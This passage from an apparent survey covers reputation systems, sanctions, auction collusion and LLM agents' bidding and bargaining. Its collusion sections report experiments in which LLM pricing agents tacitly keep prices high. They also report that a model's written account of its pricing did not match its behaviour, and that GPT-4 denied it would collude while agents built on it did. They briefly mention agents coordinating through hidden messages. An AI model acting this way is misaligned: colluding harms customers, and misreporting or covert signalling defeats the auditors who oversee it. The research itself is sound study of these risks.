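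The evidence on bad ratings is mixed. One or two negative ratings made no detectable difference to the new postcard sellers, but that test had only 35 pairs. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after its first negative rating. Some of that fall may be due to whatever annoyed the customer rather than to the rating itself.

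A small premium doesn't prove that a reputation system is failing, because buyers have less reason to pay extra for a good record once the system has driven out most of the bad sellers (*Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets*, 2023). But a seller who cheats bears only part of the resulting loss. Nosko and Tadelis found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that buyers judge the whole platform by a single transaction, so honest sellers lose business too.

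### EigenTrust with three agents

The reliability of ratings depends on the agents who give them. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) weight each agent's opinion by that agent's own reputation. Since each reputation depends on the others, the algorithm recalculates them repeatedly until they settle.

Each agent scores every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, and treats negative scores as zero. It then divides its trust among the others in proportion to their scores. Suppose A, B and C have dealt with one another as follows.

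| Rater | Net good dealings | How the rater divides its trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 with B, 1 with C | 75% to B, 25% to C |
| B | 4 with A, −2 with C | 100% to A |
| C | 1 with A, 1 with B | 50% to A, 50% to B |

The designer also names some agents that everyone trusts from the start, here only A. In each round, every agent passes on its current trust in these proportions. The new scores are

***t***′ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ***t*** + *a****p***,

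where ***t*** is the list of current scores, *C* is the table of percentages, ***p*** gives all its weight to A, and *a* is the share of trust that returns to A in every round. Let *a* be 0.2.

A starts with all the trust. After one round, the scores of A, B and C are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. After two, they are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04. The swings shrink until the scores settle at about 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11. C ends up last because B, whose opinion has a lot of weight, gives it no trust.

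If B and C collude by giving all their trust to each other, the scores settle at 0.20, 0.42 and 0.38 instead. Their combined share rises from 47% to 80%, and it would rise to 100% without the 0.2 that returns to A. A closed group like this ends up with 1/*a* times the trust that outsiders pass to it in each round, which is five times here. The defence therefore depends on honest agents withdrawing their trust once B or C cheats them.

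An agent must not calculate its own score, so EigenTrust assigns the job to several others and takes the majority result. Kamvar and colleagues tested it in simulated file-sharing networks where malicious members uploaded fake files. When 40% of members were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fake downloads came from honest users who occasionally uploaded a bad file by mistake.

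When members always downloaded from the member with the highest score, that member also ended up serving almost everyone. In the simulations, members therefore chose sources at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of choosing a member with no score so that newcomers could build one. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly rejoining under new names.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

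The attackers did better when they uploaded some genuine files. Doing so half the time raised the share of fake downloads to 28%. Dividing the work was more efficient still. Some members uploaded only genuine files, so rating them on their own uploads would never expose them. They used the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices who uploaded only fakes. This spread about 5,000 fakes for every 500 genuine uploads, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker uploaded both.

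Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust doesn't address a member who sends a virus once in every hundred requests. That member's record is 99% good, but a count of good and bad deals doesn't measure how much harm each one did.

A seller can use a good reputation to commit one large fraud. Suppose a seller makes one sale a week, its reputation adds 8 to the profit on each sale, and it values next week's profit at 99% of this week's. The future premium is worth 8 × 0.99/0.01 = 792. If the seller can start again under a new name and lose only that premium, it gains from any fraud worth more than 792. It can also take many orders at once and disappear before the first complaint arrives. The market can limit the value of a seller's open orders or withhold payment until the goods arrive. A software agent may be able to complete hundreds of small honest jobs with little effort in order to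 qualify for a large one.

Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. These sellers may have been exploiting their good reputations before leaving, or they may have left because their businesses were failing. Their 2004 working paper describes how a trader can build a reputation by buying cheap items and collecting good ratings as a buyer before starting to sell.

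Unfair ratings can also come from accomplices or competitors, and honest users may not leave ratings at all. About half of eBay's buyers left a rating, and sellers received negative ones only 1% of the time. One reason was that a seller could retaliate by rating the buyer negatively. eBay stopped allowing sellers to do this in 2008. A platform can instead hide both ratings until both parties have submitted them.

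Making critics give up or risk reputation reduces spiteful ratings but also discourages honest ones. On the programming site Stack Overflow, voters lose a point of reputation when they vote down an answer. In Prost's design for a scientific publishing network, critics stake some of their reputation and lose it if later evidence contradicts them. In his simulations, though, the evidence needed to settle a criticism was seldom available.

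Prost also proposes ranking participants by the lowest of several scores. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 with its regular customers, some of whom are accomplices, and 0.2 with independent reviewers. The accomplices can raise its average, now 0.55, by praising it more, but its minimum stays at 0.2. In the simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank under this rule, but the ranking also reflected the quality of honest participants less accurately, because a single low score is enough to lower their rank.

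### Norms and the cost of enforcing them

Agents with bad reputations lose business, but a group of agents may also want rules about how its members behave. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules, called "social laws", for artificial agents. A typical law requires warehouse robots to drive one way along each aisle. A useful law prevents collisions but still lets every robot reach its goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general.

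Some laws need no enforcement because agents gain nothing by breaking them. If everyone else drives on the right, a robot that drives on the left puts itself in danger. Shoham and Tennenholtz also studied how such conventions can arise without a designer, when each agent switches to whichever action has recently earned it more. When agents can gain by breaking a law, somebody has to impose sanctions.

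Suppose ten agents share a server and agree not to run heavy jobs by day. One breaks the rule, and each of the other nine loses 1 unit of payoff. Any of them could prevent one further offence by blocking the offender for a while, but would lose 2 units by doing so. Blocking would save the group 9 units, but the agent that did it would save only 1 and so lose 1 overall. Each agent therefore prefers to leave the blocking to another. If the other eight each gave the blocking agent 0.25 units, it would gain 1 overall, but each of them would also prefer to let the rest contribute.

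Fudenberg and Maskin's answer is to punish agents that fail to punish, which requires the agents to see who could have acted and didn't. Ethereum avoids this requirement by rewarding validators for proof of an offence. The least burdensome sanction is one that the punisher would choose anyway, such as refusing a job from an agent that probably won't pay. Refusing to deal stops working when the offender is also the best supplier, because a boycott then hurts the agents that join it. Agents may also sanction rivals that have done nothing wrong, and experiments have begun to test how language models use the power to sanction.

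### When everything behind the name can change

A language-model agent can change more abruptly than a human seller. Its owner can replace the model overnight, rewrite its instructions or sell the account, and the ratings stay with the name. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that EigenTrust and similar schemes assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with agents whose code changes.

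Zhang and colleagues' remedy links the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain, so that others can check all three. They also adapt EigenTrust to keep a separate score for each topic, so an agent can't use a record of 200 good translations to win work handling payments. But an honest agent must also build its reputation from scratch in each new topic. They tested the separate scores only in simulations, against colluding agents that behave well in one topic to gain trust in another, and have yet to work out when a low score should lead to punishment.

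A reputation can help buyers predict performance or deter cheating, and the two uses call for different records. To predict how the next job will go, buyers need the record of the particular model, instructions and tools that will do it. To deter cheating, the record has to follow whoever loses money when it worsens, usually the owner. An agent that exists for a single afternoon has no future business to lose, but its owner may expect years of it.

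If the record were tied to the code alone, so that every change wiped out the score, an owner would hesitate to fix a security hole. But if changes never affected the score, an owner could earn it with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A compromise is to discount old ratings after a major change. Under the beta formula, counting them at a tenth of their weight would lower the score for 98 good jobs and 2 bad ones from 0.97 to 0.90, and new ratings would soon outweigh the old ones.

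If an agent's model changes often, buyers may not have time to learn what kind of agent it is. Simulations in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, based on eBay data, suggest that a seller's ratings reveal what kind of seller it is after about 100 transactions. An agent that gets a new model every 50 jobs would never reach that point, unless buyers could pool the records of all the agents that use the same model.

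Pooling requires knowing which model each agent uses. A fingerprint of the agent's own code doesn't reveal this if the model runs on another company's servers, because that company can replace the model while the code stays the same. The agent's owner may not know about the change.

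## Collusion among agents

VCG makes honesty the best strategy for each bidder acting alone, but two bidders who change their bids together can defeat it. Suppose agent A values one item at 5, agent B values another at 5, and a rival offers 12 for both. If everyone bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 10, the total value A and B lose by not getting the items. But if A and B each bid 12, their combined bid of 24 beats the rival's 12.

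VCG charges A for the loss it causes the others. Without A, the highest total value the others could get is 12, whether the auction gives both items to the rival or gives B its item. With A, B still gets its item, for which it bid 12. A therefore pays 12 − 12 = 0, and by the same calculation so does B.

| Bids by A and B | Winner | A pays | B pays | Seller receives | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
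| 5 and 5 | Rival | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 and 5 | A and B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 12 and 12 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If only A inflates its bid, it pays 7 for an item worth 5 to it, so each agent depends on the other to keep its word. One owner posing as both bidders would not have this problem. But neither agent has a reason to break the agreement, because once B has bid 12, A gets its item for nothing whether it bids 12 or 5. The rival could win only by paying 24 for items worth 12 to it. The dishonest bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

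### Guarantees for groups

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. Neither this property nor false-name-proofness implies the other, and Yokoo and colleagues give a counterexample for each direction.

Suppose two bidders prefer different items, and each values its favourite at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. VCG is false-name-proof in this market. If both bid honestly, each gets its favourite and pays 8, but if both pretend to want only their favourite, they pay nothing. Now suppose a seller fixes a price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group gains by lying, but a single bidder can improve its chances by entering under several names.

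Few useful rules are group strategy-proof, but the median rule for placing a depot on a road is. With sites at kilometres 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80, the companies at 60 and 80 can't move the depot closer to themselves than kilometre 30 unless a company at 30 or below helps them, and that company would end up farther from the depot.

However, the definition does not account for bribes. If the company at 30 reports 60, the depot moves 30 km closer to each of the two companies beyond it and 30 km away from the liar. If a kilometre is worth the same to all three, the two companies that benefit can compensate the liar and still gain. In 2005, Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline studied groups whose members can pay one another. They found that when each agent's type is a single number, essentially the only mechanisms that resist such groups offer each agent a price fixed in advance, so the designer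 has to guess the right prices.

### High prices without an agreement

A and B had to coordinate their bids, but sellers who compete repeatedly may not need to, because the threat of retaliation can keep prices high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors tested whether simple learning programs would come to keep prices high this way on their own.

Many later experiments use the same market. Two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit, and a seller that undercuts the other wins some but not all of its customers. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92.

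Calvano's programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score *Q*(*s*, *p*) for setting price *p* after the sellers charged the pair of prices *s* in the previous round. After each round it updates the score:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [ π + δ max over *p*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) ].

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, δ is the weight on the future, and α sets how fast the scores change. The program usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time goes on. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price.

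Researchers dispute how much this shows. Lee (2026) summarises the main objections in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. A program that stops experimenting too early may keep its price high only because it never discovered that undercutting pays. Programs that also learn what other prices would have earned can end up charging competitive prices.

Training also takes a long time. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, treat Q-learning programs as trained once their preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need 274 years to complete that many rounds.

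Learning methods other than Q-learning often lead to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven of these methods against one another in all 28 pairings, including each against itself. In their market, the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 pairings had ended near the competitive price.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. The researchers had to infer from prices when each station had adopted the software, and they could not tell whether the programs had learned to avoid competition or the owners had set them up to do so. So there is good evidence that pricing software can raise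 prices, but much less that it learns to do so unaided.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation in the prompt. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

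Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts tested, with 21 runs each. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the prompt that included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". Prices were lower under the other prompt, which included a statement that lower prices usually increase sales volume.

Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent set higher prices than it had originally, so such plans were at least part of the cause of the high prices. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned.

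Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each setting ten times. When they prompted both agents to value the next round's profit at 95% of this round's, the average price was 1.80, 22% above the competitive level. When they prompted both to ignore the future, the agents charged the competitive price. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one led to prices 10% above the competitive level.

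They also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added and does not emerge with five. But they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

| Sellers | Average price | Excess over 1.47, as reported | Excess over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
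|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Measured this way, four sellers overcharged about as much as two. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market, 2.00. Prices among five sellers never settled, and the 15% figure for them is based on the lowest price in the final round, so it may be an underestimate.

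Results depend heavily on which model the sellers use. Lee ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds, 20 times for each combination of models, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with as little reasoning as each allowed. The sellers were prompted only to pursue long-run profit. When all four used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

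Markets that mixed models were on average no less collusive than markets with a single model, although the market with one seller per model was less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices and raised prices in the markets it joined. The other sellers then priced a few cents below it, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. It therefore earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude sellers that undercut it.

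In all these experiments, the agents could influence each other only through prices. Agents that can exchange text may also coordinate through hidden messages, a risk that Reid and colleagues list for multi-agent systems.

### Changing the auction

If winners had to pay their own bids, A and B would need to pay more than 12 to beat the rival, for items worth 10 to them. A pay-as-bid auction also makes it harder for bidders to keep an agreement. Suppose two bidders value a single item at 10 and 9 and agree that the second will stay out. In a second-price auction, the first bids 10 and pays nothing, and the second can't profit by bidding because it would have to pay 10 to win. In a pay-as-bid auction, the first has to bid low to benefit from the deal. If it bids 1, the second can win with a bid of 2.

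The drawback is that honest bidding is no longer the best strategy. Collusion can also return when the auction is repeated. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in repeated pay-as-bid auctions for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have left them with almost no profit. When the prompt stressed that lower bids save money, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round. When it stressed that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%.

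A minimum price limits the damage in either format. With a minimum of 4 per item, A and B would still win the VCG auction but would pay 8 instead of nothing. A minimum above 5 would make their scheme unprofitable, but the seller might then fail to sell items that somebody wanted.

### Limiting what agents see

An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't easily tell when to retaliate. In the DeepSeek experiments by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one seller's past prices from the other cut the excess over the competitive price from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, the excess fell proportionally less, from 57% to 42%.

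Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of their agents at a time, with five runs for each version. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved their measure of overpricing, and so did replacing the full price history with a summary. Asking agents for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Agents that had only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 50 rounds set close to competitive prices, scoring 0.13 on an index where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly.

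Hiding rivals' prices can fail to prevent collusion when sellers use different kinds of agents. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26, which was lower than the 0.36 in a run where both agents could see prices, but still twice the top of the competitive range, about 0.13. A platform often can't hide prices anyway, because customers need to see them and a rival can look at the same page.

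### Warnings, fines and rewards for informers

The easiest intervention is to tell agents not to collude. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared such a warning with two other measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4. Each condition had only seven runs.

| Measure | Overpricing (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
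|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning that a regulator is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices around 1.47 | −0.37 |

The damages work like a tax. In every round, each seller loses its accumulated overcharges multiplied by a probability of detection that rises with the market price. Garra did not tell the agents the formula, so they could learn about the penalty only from their lower profits. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily add one. Under the other prompt, the agents priced slightly below the competitive level even without intervention.

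Other studies disagree about whether warning agents against collusion works. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Few firms would willingly use a prompt that eliminates nearly all their profit. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, with 90 runs per condition. On a scale where higher tiers mean more collusion, prohibiting it in the prompt lowered the median tier only from 3.5 to 3.0. With GPT-5-mini, the average tier was higher under the prohibition.

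Adding official warnings, fines and suspensions lowered the median to 2.0. But 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction, so the agents seem to have responded mainly to actual penalties rather than the threat of them.

Competition authorities also use leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess. Suppose a member expects another 60 in profit if nobody reports the cartel and a fine of 200 if its partner reports first. If the chance of that is *q*, staying silent is worth

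60(1 − *q*) − 200*q* = 60 − 260*q*.

Confessing first avoids the fine but ends the profit, so it is the better choice only when *q* exceeds about 23%. If the authority adds a reward of 40, the threshold falls to about 8%, and even slight distrust can break up the cartel.

Leniency suits a pair like A and B, who made a deal that either could disclose. It does little against agents that never made a deal, since they have no agreement to confess or evidence to hand over.

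### Monitoring prices

To charge damages for high prices, a regulator has to know what the competitive price would have been. The experimenters could calculate it because they had chosen the costs and demand themselves. In a real market, a price rise may reflect a shortage, and a high price may be a mistake, as GPT-5 nano's was.

The agents' written reasoning is not enough to identify collusion either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but its account of how it chose prices did not match its behaviour. The model whose account best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price, so an auditor could read an accurate explanation and still miss the harm.

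Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors should test the whole pricing system, including its memory and the data it sees, against different rivals and in different markets. In their experiments, customers kept 95% of the available surplus with one agent setup and only 15% with another. They also want regulators to examine individual transactions, since the same average price can come from a stable high price or from cycles of price increases and undercutting.

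### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A seller that watches a rival's prices and independently decides not to undercut them normally violates neither law. Firms whose separate agents learn to keep prices high, without any contact or plan between the firms, generally don't violate them either, even though customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Lawyers disagree about whether existing rules can be interpreted to cover such cases.

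Antitrust law applies more readily when people arrange the coordination or share information that makes it possible. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a company that makes rent-setting software, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. The law would be harder to apply to two landlords who each gave an agent only public listings.

Firms still can't assume that delegating pricing to a model protects them legally. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a firm can deploy an agent that colludes in good faith, without expecting it to. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no, although agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments.

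One proposal is to hold the deploying firm liable for its agent's conduct, whatever the firm intended. Lawmakers would have to decide which conduct to penalise. A law that penalised whoever raised prices first would have caught the Gemini sellers in Lee's mixed markets but missed the DeepSeek sellers, which followed and earned more. Damages based on each firm's own overcharge, like those Garra tested, would apply to both.

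## How language-model agents behave under incentives

Proofs in mechanism design assume that an agent picks whatever gives its owner the highest payoff. Language models can fail to do this for at least three reasons. They can make mistakes, for example by misunderstanding how an auction sets its price. Their training may have made them fair or generous, so they give away money their owner would rather keep. They may also react to the wording of the rules, even when it doesn't change any payoff.

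A designer needs to know which reason applies, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes but can still be generous. If wording changes what agents do, a proof about the rules isn't enough, and the designer also has to test the text the agents will read.

### Bidding in a second-price auction

A second-price auction is a good test because bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, each valuing the item at a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. They chose four older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's true value, in dollars.

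| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average, so they risked losing auctions they could have won at a profit. The most common plan was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to underbid in 66% of cases when winners paid their own bids and in 68% when they paid the second-highest bid, so it hardly reacted to the payment rule.

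In the rising-price version, the price climbs in small steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. Honest play leads to almost the same result as in the sealed auction, but an agent can see at each step that staying in is safe while the price is below its value.

Explaining the sealed auction also helped. Without an explanation, bids missed the true value by an average of $3.20, counting both overbids and underbids. The error fell to $1.95 when Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. It fell to $1.29 when they also explained what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one. Both effects look fairly clear on their own, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the twenty prompts tested.

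Some other prompts made the bids worse. Asking agents to think about their rivals' bids raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, even though honest bidding is best whatever a bidder's attitude to risk. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to consider the worst case, 43% of the written plans did so, up from 2%, but the bids did not detectably improve.

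Newer models have largely stopped making this mistake. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since replaced by newer versions, bid an average of 3 cents away from their true values. But one accurate rewording of the rule, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude's average error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini's from $0.12 to $2.24. Both GPT-5 models kept bidding their true values. Claude often worked out the right strategy for a different auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. With three bidders whose values are evenly spread, each should bid two-thirds of their value in that auction, so a bidder with a value of 30 would bid 20. In a second-price auction, that bidder would lose to a rival bidding 25 and miss a gain of 5.

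A wrong bid can also go unnoticed. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two older open models from Meta. The winner's true value was 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every auction, so checking only the outcomes would not have shown which model bid truthfully.

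When winners pay their own bids, an agent has to calculate how far below its value to bid. Suppose an agent values an item at 10, and a bid of 6 wins half the time while a bid of 8 wins 80% of the time. The lower bid earns 2 on average and the higher one 1.6. Khaleti (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small open models this kind of information, based partly on closing prices from eBay. With their reasoning fixed at 768 tokens, wrong answers on the eBay data made them earn 7% to 17% less than an exact calculator would have. When they could reason for up to 4,096 tokens and stop on their own, five of them closed 91% to 100% of the gap between a model that did no reasoning and the calculator. Much of the loss therefore came from errors that the models avoided with a little more computing.

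### Selling a task one step at a time

Auctions can also organise work that takes several steps. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) had each agent buy an unfinished task, do one step and auction the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Each agent pays the one before it, so an agent earns more if it hands on something that others want to buy.

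Suppose the reward is $1 and the last step costs 10 cents, so the unfinished task is worth 90 cents to the agent that will complete it. If a rival would pay up to 80 cents, the agent bids slightly more and keeps nearly 10 cents. Bidding less than the task is worth is called shading, and an agent that pays its own bid must shade to make any profit. But if the agent has no rival, it can bid 1 cent. The previous agent then cannot recover its costs and leaves the market, which may leave another buyer without a rival one step earlier.

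Gemp and colleagues saw this collapse in a simulated translation market with one agent for each pair of languages. A second-price auction in which sellers still received the highest bid kept payments going, but the platform had to cover the difference, which reached 88 cents at one step of a task worth $1. With several agents of differing costs at each step, bidding led to the cheapest route without a subsidy. Two of the four bidding methods did poorly with only two agents per step, but all of them worked with four agents. Under perfect competition, however, exact copies of an agent would bid its profit down to zero, leaving it no reason to take part.

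In a second test, agents with access to different document collections sold their findings to an agent that wrote the answer. All of them used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent using the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.8% correctly but cost about ten times as much per question.

Small neural networks set these bids, rather than the language models themselves, because language models judge their own costs and chances of success poorly. Training lowered an agent's bids when it won and raised them when it lost. With another training method, the success rate was only 40%. So the market can work when bidders have learned to follow profit, but a language model merely told to make a profit may not bid this way. A central model also scored each agent's relevance. The experiments did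 not include agents that colluded or bid maliciously.

### Knowing too much about the other side

In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell goods for them for a week. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The number of deals does not show how good they were. Microsoft researchers could check this in their simulated Magentic Marketplace. They reported in 2025 that customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained more from answering quickly than from offering something better. The order in which offers arrive should not matter to an agent that compares payoffs.

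Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models in markets, setting every value themselves and telling each agent to maximise its own gain. One market was a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The table shows the share of the maximum possible welfare that copies of the same model achieved.

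| Model | Agents know only who values the good more or has lower costs | Agents know every value and cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but more of them failed to trade. Suppose a buyer values the good at 80, the seller's cost is 40, and both know this. The seller may ask for 70 while the buyer offers only 50, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 40. Any price between 40 and 80 would be an equilibrium if both named it, but each agent tried to get the better end of the range, misjudged how far the other would give way, and could not revise its price. The GPT, Gemini and Sonnet models in the table have since been superseded, but Opus 5.5 had one of the largest losses.

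More information was not always harmful. In another test, two agents with different goods bargained over a swap. Suppose A owns good X and values each unit of X at 2 and each unit of Y at 3, while B owns good Y and values each unit of X at 5 and each unit of Y at 2. If they swap two units of X for two of Y, A gains 2 and B gains 6. If A knows B's exact values, it can work out that B would still gain 1 by giving two units of Y for one unit of X. That deal raises A's gain to 4 but cuts the total gain from 8 to 5.

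Demands of this sort became more common for several models once the agents knew exact values rather than just which good the other agent preferred. GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. But Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, because knowing the values helped it find better swaps. With ten goods, where good swaps are harder to find, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models and hardly changed it for GPT-6 Sol. A designer can also give the exact values to a mediator, which proposes a deal for the agents to accept or reject. In the tests, this achieved nearly the maximum total.

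### Even splits and hard bargains

An agent that splits the gains evenly may be generous, or it may have missed a better deal. In the bargaining test by Albayaydh and Zhao, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Each gets 200 if it takes all of the good it prefers, but only 150, or 75% of the best total, if they split both goods evenly. When the two Llama models talked freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75% and 76%. Generosity cannot explain this, since a generous agent would also want the deal that makes both better off. Requiring formal offers and checking them for errors raised the averages to 78% and 83%.

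Bargaining over a single price is a better test of generosity, because the price only divides a fixed gain. In the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers, and whoever sent the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that started also made the last offer. If both agents know the cost and value and care only about their own gain, the starter should get almost everything, whether there are two messages or six.

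Grok 4.7 came fairly close to this even with six messages, as sellers kept 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, split the gain much more evenly with six messages than with two. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.24 with two messages, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6, and 0.92 with six, or about 64 to 36. A fixed preference for fairness can't explain both results. The model seems to have become more accommodating when it had enough messages for a conversation, although its position was just as strong in theory.

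Some agents also made mistakes in these negotiations. When Claude Sonnet 5 did not know the other side's exact value or cost, it sometimes tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. This happened in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side, and never when it knew everything.

### Sharing a budget

Any generosity that models learn in training looks weak when owners tell agents to compete. In the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, models that had to maximise their own points cooperated very little without contracts. David Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, now long superseded, cooperated much less than some non-reasoning models in a repeated public-goods game. This happened even though the agents could join a group that used sanctions. Reasoning need not be the cause, since Gemini 3 Flash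 did no better in Tewolde and colleagues' games with its reasoning turned off.

Most owners, though, will give an agent a job and never mention points. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this case with agents that served different users but drew on the same resource. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a night's budget of computing tokens that could not cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The first two rows of the table show the share of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

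| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
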